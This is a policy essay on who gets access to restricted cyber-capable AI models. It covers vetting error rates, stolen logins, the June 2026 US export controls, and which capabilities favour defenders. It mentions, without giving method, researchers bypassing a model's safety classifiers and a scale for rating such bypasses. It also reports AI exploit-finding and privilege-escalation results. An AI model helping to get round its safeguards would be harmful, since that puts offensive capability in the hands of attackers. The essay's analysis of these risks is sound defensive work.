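Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted model and 1% are malicious. Vetting stops 95% of the malicious applicants but also refuses 10% of the honest ones. These rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones.

The developer admits five of the 100 malicious applicants and refuses 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. More than nine in ten of the people it refuses are therefore honest, even though the vetting is good at spotting attackers.

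Each applicant has a 0.05% chance of being a malicious person who gets through (1% × 5%). If applicants are independent of each other, the chance that at least one malicious person gets in is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

where n is the number of applicants.

| Applicants | Malicious users admitted, on average | Chance of admitting at least one | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 5 |
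| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5 | Over 99% | 990 |

Stricter vetting would turn away many defenders and could still let an attacker in. If 100 of 10,000 applicants were malicious, and the developer stopped 99% of them by refusing 30% of honest applicants, it would turn away 2,970 defenders and still have a 63% chance of admitting at least one attacker. To lower that chance to 2.5%, the same as with 50 applicants, it would have to stop 99.975% of malicious applicants.

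At these rates, the developer admits about 1,800 honest users for each malicious one, whether 50 people apply or 10,000, so the small programme isn't necessarily better. If each attacker does a fixed amount of harm and each defender prevents a fixed amount, a programme worth running for 50 applicants is also worth running for 10,000.

A short list of approved users is better when a single malicious user can do most of the possible harm, for instance by publishing hundreds of working exploits. More malicious users would then add little harm, so the developer should try hard to admit none. A short list is also better when the first 50 defenders protect far more people than the next 50. Apple and Microsoft, for example, can fix software that billions of people use, while the ten-thousandth applicant may protect one office. Both conditions probably apply to the most capable cyber models, which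 would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI check more people lightly and fewer people thoroughly.

The rates would also differ between programmes. A developer that invites 50 well-known companies can expect almost none of them to be criminal, whereas a public application form attracts people who want to misuse the model. A determined attacker can also keep applying, while an honest researcher is more likely to give up after one refusal. If an attacker uses a new false identity each time and has a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt, the chance of getting through at least once is better than even after 14 attempts.

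Developers face the same trade-off when they judge single requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. In June it trained a new classifier to stop one technique for getting around the safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more requests for ordinary coding and debugging.

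### Stolen logins and insiders

Vetting happens when somebody applies, but a thief can steal an approved user's login later. The name, employer and stated purpose on the account are still genuine, so only the thief's behaviour can reveal the theft. An insider, an approved user who turns to crime or secretly works for someone else, is even harder to detect because most of what they do is their normal job.

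This makes a short list less safe than it looks in the table, because each organisation on the list can have many users whose logins could be stolen. If 50 organisations each have 75 users, 3,750 people can reach the model. If 1 in 1,000 accounts is stolen each year, as in the earlier example, the chance that an attacker gets at least one of these logins in a year is about 98%, compared with 2.5% for a malicious applicant getting in. With only 25 users per organisation, it would be about 71%. Rules about how members log in may therefore protect a small programme more than further background checks on them.

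How quickly the developer notices intruders also matters. Five intruders who each have ten days with a model get 50 days of use in total, while one who goes unnoticed for a year gets 365.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group without permission got access to Claude Mythos, a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. The group reportedly used it for harmless things such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating, and there was no sign at the time that anyone had compromised its own systems. The access programme had about 50 members, but vetting them more strictly might not have helped, because nobody had approved these users.

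A more serious claim, that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos, remains unconfirmed. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said the US government suspected this. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the evidence for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

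These reports can't show how common unauthorised use is. A group that builds websites and talks about it is much easier to discover than an intelligence service that uses the model quietly.

### Agencies, companies and allies that do both

Some users both defend and attack, so even perfect information about a user would not always settle whether to admit them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helps hospitals and businesses protect themselves, and it is part of GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign computers. A developer that refused GCHQ access would shut out some of the country's most important defenders.

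The US National Security Agency (NSA) also both attacks and defends networks, and it had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* comments that the government seemed to want the model's abilities for itself. The government may simply have worried about leaks. Either way, the NSA could use Mythos while many companies defending their own networks could not.

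Security companies can also end up supplying both defenders and attackers. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that testers use to imitate an intruder, became popular with criminals, who used pirated copies. This did not require any dishonesty by its makers. Vetting such a company therefore means checking who buys its products and how well it keeps them from everyone else, as well as who works there. A company that sells exploits to governments is harder to judge, because its customers may use them against criminals, journalists or each other.

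Rival governments also disagree about who counts as a defender. A Chinese developer with a restricted model would presumably admit Chinese agencies and refuse American ones, for the same reasons Anthropic does the opposite. A "defenders first" policy then gives access to the developer's own side first, and it lowers the total risk only if that side mostly uses the capability to repair things.

### How the US government decides whether to report a flaw

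Whether an agency that both attacks and defends computer systems helps repair them depends partly on whether it discloses the flaws it finds or keeps them secret. American agencies are supposed to decide this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017.

An agency that learns of a software flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation either to tell the software's maker or to keep it secret. The NSA handles the paperwork and passes the submission to other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they agree. If they disagree, the agencies' experts try to reach a compromise, and if that fails, a board decides. The board includes intelligence and defence agencies as well as civilian departments such as Commerce, Energy and the Treasury.

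The board has to weigh several things:

- how many people use the product, and how much harm an attacker could do
- how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw
- whether the maker can fix it, and whether users will install the fix
- how valuable the flaw is for spying, military operations or police work
- what would happen to American companies and foreign relations if people learned that the government had known

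If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year. The rules also allow exceptions, for example when a foreign partner or private seller supplied the flaw on condition that the government not disclose it.

The process gives agencies that want a flaw fixed a formal say, which can prevent some cases like EternalBlue. But the board meets in secret, so outsiders can't check how it balances competing interests. The process also seems poorly suited to AI, because agencies that debate flaws one at a time would struggle with the thousands that a model like Mythos can find. If rediscovery is becoming more common, the board also has more reason to report each flaw and less time to decide.

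A developer could require an agency to promptly disclose the vulnerabilities it finds with the developer's model, but it would struggle to enforce this because it couldn't see what the agency found on a classified network. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which agencies exchange information about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Under the same order, developers can voluntarily let the government preview the most capable models before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. If developers cooperate, the first outside user of a dangerous model will usually be a government that both attacks and defends.

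### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after that order, the US government itself decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, and it drew the line by nationality.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, could use either model.

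The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which a foreign employee might use without logging in to Anthropic.

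The government's immediate concern was a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, but the legal grounds were broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

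Those concerns had some basis. If someone could remove all of Fable's safeguards, any member of the public could have a model like Mythos, which Anthropic had called dangerous. Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world on those grounds.

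Anthropic objected that the trick was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. When it later tested eight other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, all of them, including much weaker ones, could produce it. It said that if everyone had to recall products over findings like this, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is fair, transparent and set out in law.

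Much, but not all, of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. So this trick looks like a weak reason to control this model. If the government did have good evidence that a Chinese group was using Mythos, it had a much better reason, but it has not made that evidence public.

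It is also unclear whether the government had the power to issue the order. For years, the Commerce Department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that some members thought the existing law didn't cover it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

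On 26 June the government allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained off until 1 July. That order makes sense if officials trusted the chosen partners more than they trusted Fable's safeguards.

OpenAI announced the same day that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that about 20 customers had approval and that OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. It said that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", but accepted it as a temporary step towards a wider release.

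Congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." A company that the government left out could not tell whether it had failed a security test, lacked contacts in Washington or gone unnoticed. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a common scale for judging such tricks. It rates tricks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they unlock, and how easy they are to use and to find. The scale might help officials decide when to act, but it would not help them decide whom to exempt.

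### What allied defenders lost

Nationality is a very unreliable way to tell defenders from attackers. The order barred every honest foreigner and would have let in every American criminal. Nationality fits the government's worry about foreign spies somewhat better, but a spy with an American's login would still have got in.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, lost its access, while some early American testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, asked for an exemption, and Washington replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

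The immediate damage was probably small. Key (2026) notes in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Fable had been available for only a few days, so few organisations had come to depend on it. Losing access could matter more to a defender trying to use a short head start. If an organisation that joined Glasswing on 2 June had no access from 12 to 30 June, it lost about a fifth of its lead over attackers using GLM-5.3. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners' access to Mythos 5, so some of them may have lost more.

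Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls but kept the power to withdraw access again. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with GPS. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, because Washington might switch off the GPS signal. They expect allies to look for alternatives to American AI in the same way, but think very few countries can afford to train leading models.

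Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models they can run themselves. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, though, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. A European hospital that switched to them would no longer need US permission and could keep the copies it had, but it might depend on China for the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend ordinary security work, which doesn't depend on a foreign government.

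### Records that would test the vetting

When a developer reports how many accounts it closed for misuse, the figure includes only the attackers it caught. A very low figure may mean either that its vetting is excellent or that its monitoring is poor.

A company could measure what share of attackers get through its screening by hiring testers to apply with false identities and invented employers. If it stopped all of 60 such applicants, outsiders could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5% of them. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to stop about 300 in a row. The testers would need to be as skilled as real attackers, or the screening would look more effective than it is.

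The developer could measure how many honest people it refuses by having independent reviewers spend much longer on a random sample of refusals. It should publish the results by country and size of organisation, because the refusal rate could be 10% on average but 50% for small companies or for researchers in poorer countries.

To check for insiders and stolen logins, reviewers would need to examine a random sample of approved accounts, including ones that never set off an alarm. They would also need to know how long each stolen login worked before someone disabled it. This requires old records, because break-ins are often discovered months after they happen. If a developer keeps no logs, or deletes them after 30 days, nobody can later check whether the intruder was one of its approved users.

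Governments could publish similar figures about their own decisions. For the June controls, the government could report how many organisations asked for an exemption, how many got one, how long applicants waited and what criteria officials used. Outsiders could then see, without learning any names, whether it had turned away many hospitals and power companies to stop a few spies.

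## Capabilities that favour defenders because they need inside access

Every check on users lets some attackers through. A developer could depend less on these checks by favouring capabilities that work well only with something defenders already have. For example, an AI might read a hospital's network logs and pick out an intruder. A criminal can download the same AI, but doesn't have the hospital's logs to run it on.

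Defenders usually hold four things that outsiders lack:

- source code and design documents, which show how a system works and what its makers meant it to do
- activity records, such as logs of who signed in and which files they opened
- authority to change the system, for example by installing a patch or closing an account
- knowledge of normal operation, such as the fact that the payroll server sends a large file to the bank every month

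### Source code and design documents

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with and without source code. Each model could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, against a live copy of an open-source web application with a known flaw. A model passed only if it found a working exploit for the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 without source code, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the code.

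These figures show how much the newer model improves results with and without the source code. They don't show how much the code itself helps, because both models had it in the second comparison. Suppose, with invented starting numbers, that the older model misses 40 of 100 flaws without the code and 20 with it. The newer model then misses about 23 and 9. An attacker without the code now finds 77 flaws instead of 60, while a defender with the code finds 91 instead of 80, so the attacker gains more.

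But the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the two sides find flaws independently and the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker has 12 usable flaws with the older model (20% of 60) and about 7 with the newer one (9% of 77). If the defender also had to work without the code, the attacker would have about 18 with the newer model. In this example, having the code still protects the defender when both sides have the newer model.

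XBOW also found that taking away the live website hurt performance more than taking away the code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Other flaws come from a website's settings or from safe components combined unsafely, so they may not be visible in the code. XBOW sells live-site testing, so it has an interest in this result. If the result is right, attackers already have the more useful of the two, because anyone can visit a public website. But the owner can still test a private copy without worrying about setting off alarms.

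Design documents help most with logic flaws, in which a program does something its makers never meant to allow. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can often work out the intended behaviour from the code, for instance that a login page should let in only authorised users. It would have more trouble judging whether a nurse should be able to open records from another ward, because that depends on the hospital's rules.

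Anthropic's Claude Security lets customers supply such rules. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026), customers can describe how they run their software and edit a threat model, which sets out what an attacker might target and how. Vanta, a compliance company, said the findings matched its priorities once it had added its own risk policy. This is one customer's opinion, but it fits XBOW's experience that Mythos Preview sometimes rejected real flaws because the written rules were narrower than intended.

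### Authority to change the system

Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by late May. The customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, while Anthropic found the open-source flaws with the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code.

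A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign it to an employee, test a patch on its own systems and install it without consulting anyone else. When Anthropic finds a flaw in an open-source project, it depends on a maintainer, who may be a volunteer. If the maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic has until now waited 30 days before asking an outside coordinator to help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that this wait will fall to 15 days in January 2027.

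Ownership may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic has not said how many flaws the Claude Security customers found, so nobody can calculate what share they fixed. Some of their 2,100 patches may have fixed minor flaws, whereas the 530 flaws were all serious. Companies that pay for a scanner are also probably more eager than average to fix what it finds.

A later comparison suggests the same. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's claim about its own systems. For open-source projects, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists 629 known patches for 5,087 reported flaws on 2 November, more than the 217 that Garrity found on the public ledger. An "issue" could be as minor as a weak setting, so the internal and open-source totals measure different things.

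Being able to change a system helps defenders less if their changes break it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied contests in which AI agents attacked other teams' computers while defending their own. When a defence counted only if the service kept running, there was no statistically significant difference between the agents' success rates at defending and at breaking in. The paper calls this near-parity, though there may have been too few contests to detect a real difference. The result still suggests that control over a machine doesn't guarantee an advantage over its attackers.

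### Activity records and knowledge of what is normal

Almost all the activity in a company's logs is innocent, so a detector needs data on what normal activity looks like. Suppose a company records a million sign-ins a day and an intruder makes ten of them. A detector catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent sign-ins. That produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the security team could easily overlook the nine real ones. If the detector is also given the night shift's start time and a list of staff who travel, it might wrongly flag only one in 100,000, or about ten a day.

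This knowledge doesn't transfer well between organisations. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents played the employees of an organisation, each with the access their job required, and generated 25 billion log entries. Existing systems for detecting malicious insiders did poorly when the organisational context changed. A hospital therefore can't expect a detector trained on a bank's logs to work well straight away. Similarly, an attacker who has studied the bank's logs may not know how to blend in at the hospital. The project's logs were synthetic, however, and real employees may behave less predictably.

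There is much less evidence on fraud. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A bank can compare a payment with years of the customer's earlier ones, most of which the criminal may never have seen. But Anthropic doesn't say which records the model used, or how many genuine payments it would have blocked. A controlled study could give the same model thousands of past payments, with and without the customers' histories, and count the frauds it caught and the genuine payments it blocked.

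### Testing a model with and without inside material

Developers could measure this kind of advantage before releasing a model by testing it on attack and defence, with and without the inside material, using the same systems, tools and budget. The two most important results are how well defenders do with the material and how well attackers do without it, because that is the usual situation. The other two results show how much defenders depend on the material and how much attackers would gain by stealing it.

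Testers should then repeat the measurements with the best model that attackers can already get. If defenders with inside material do much better with the new model and outsiders do only slightly better, the new model is a good candidate for wide release. If outsiders also do much better, the developer has a reason to restrict the model even if defenders gain more.

The tests would have to include defenders trying to stop the attack. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute is building simulations with active defences. Testers could run them once with full logs and once without, and compare how far the attackers get.

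**Automatic patching** mostly favours defenders because installing a patch requires authority over the system. An outsider without that authority gains little from a patch written by a model, but could use the model's explanation of the flaw to attack a system that nobody has patched. Testers should therefore count a defensive success only when the patch closes the flaw and the service keeps working, and should separately measure whether the model's output would help someone write an exploit.

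Of the four capabilities, **anomaly detection** probably favours defenders the most. It searches records for unusual activity, so it can't work without access to them. Attackers could use the same model to check whether their own behaviour looks suspicious, but they would have to guess what is normal in the target's network. The test should measure how much better attackers hide after reading a week of stolen logs.

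**Penetration testing** is a weaker example because a model can often do it without inside material. The security company Escape ran its own AI testing system on several applications with and without source code, and published the results in *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark*. The table leaves out one old training application whose flaws are widely described online.

| Application | All flaws found without the code | All flaws found with the code | High or critical flaws without the code | High or critical flaws with the code |
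|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck Store, which Escape built with deliberate flaws | 19 | 20 | 14 | 15 |
| Fider, a feedback tool | 26 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Photoview, a photo gallery | 12 | 28 | 7 | 7 |

Having the code more than doubled the number of flaws found in Photoview, but all the extra flaws were of medium or low severity. An attacker without the code would have found nearly every serious flaw in these three applications.

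Aikido, a rival company, reports almost the opposite in *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI pentesting*. It says that, across more than 1,000 tests, those with source code found seven times as many high and critical flaws as those without, and needed 15 AI agent launches per finding rather than 31. In *SEC536*, instructors at the training organisation SANS similarly describe a steep rise in serious findings from AI tests that use source code.

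Escape's comparison is closer to the proposed test because it used the same applications both times, but it covered only three. Aikido's sample is much larger, but customers who share their code may have different software from those who don't. Both companies sell testing services, so an independent group should repeat the comparison on a few dozen private applications.

Specific information about a flaw can make AI agents much better at exploiting it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five agents on 50 web flaws. The agents exploited up to 90% of the flaws when they were given accurate descriptions, but found only about half when they had to look for the flaws themselves. Defenders may have such descriptions in their own scan results and bug reports, but attackers get them too whenever someone publishes a detailed advisory or patch.

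**Binary analysis** means looking for flaws in a finished program without its source code. Companies usually sell software as binaries, the instructions a computer runs, and often remove the names programmers gave to each part. *VulDec* (2026) reports that flaw detectors built for source code tend to perform worse or fail on code reconstructed from a binary. *Veritas* (2026) got reliable results by tracing how data moves through the binary, then running the program to confirm each suspected flaw. So an outsider can find flaws this way, but needs extra steps that the program's maker, who has the source code, can skip.

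### How attackers get inside material

Better models are making those extra steps easier. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from closed-source programs and search it for flaws, checking against the original binary. They say it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave full control of a smartphone. XBOW's testers thought reverse engineering was among the model's most striking skills.

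Neither account shows how much of the source-code advantage remains. Researchers could measure this by compiling open-source programs into binaries without the original names, then comparing what a model finds in the source code and in the binaries. They would need new programs, because a model might have memorized the source code of old ones during training.

Attackers can read the same open-source code as maintainers, so they don't need to reconstruct it. The maintainers' advantage is mainly that they can change the code.

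An intruder who gets into a network gains some of the defender's advantages. A stolen employee account may give access to the company's design documents, and a stolen administrator account may let the intruder delete logs or change the system. AI can help an intruder get from employee access to administrator access. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a model that gained higher privileges on Linux machines in 95.8% of tests and cost less than a hundredth as much to run as Claude Opus. Companies can limit the damage by keeping a second copy of their logs that ordinary administrators can't alter, and by requiring two people to approve important changes.

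Tools that collect inside material also give attackers a new target, because a company's code, security policies and list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole them.

### Defenders who don't have it

Many organisations lack the inside access that is supposed to give them an advantage. A hospital that uses a contractor's booking system may have neither the source code nor the right to change it. It depends on the contractor for patches, and if the contractor has closed, there may be no one who can write them.

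Others could keep good records but don't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes many firms that rely on old software and have no system for detecting intruders. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. An AI that reads logs can't help much if the firm deletes them every night or never records them.

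Someone also has to judge what the AI finds. Companies that tested Mythos Preview and similar models got the best results when experienced researchers checked which findings were real dangers, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). A small water company may have no such person, so a shared monitoring service that keeps the records and employs the analysts would probably help it more than access to a better model.

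### When everyone has the same model

Defenders can keep an advantage after a tool has spread to everyone. Carlini and colleagues give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed many random inputs to software and check for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way to protect open-source software. Programmers can run one on new code before they release it, when attackers may have nothing to test. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually favour defenders in the same way, though they think attackers could gain in the short term.

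The advantage lasts only if attackers can't easily buy, steal or reconstruct the inside material, defenders have it and can act on it, and the model is much less useful to an attacker without it. Network logs can meet all these conditions. Even if a criminal steals last year's logs, the company can keep recording new ones and notice when someone behaves differently. Authority to change software can also give defenders a lasting advantage, because downloading a better model doesn't let a criminal send an official update to every copy of a browser. Source code is less dependable, since a thief needs to copy it only once and models are getting better at working without it.

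Anthropic already offers one tool that needs inside access, Claude Security, more widely than the model behind it. Business customers can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They connect the code by installing an app or supplying an access token, which shows that they can reach a copy of it. That is fairly good evidence that they work on the code if it is private, but very weak evidence if it is open source, because anyone can make a copy. Unless Anthropic also checks who maintains the software, an attacker could pose as an ordinary customer and ask for a list of its flaws.
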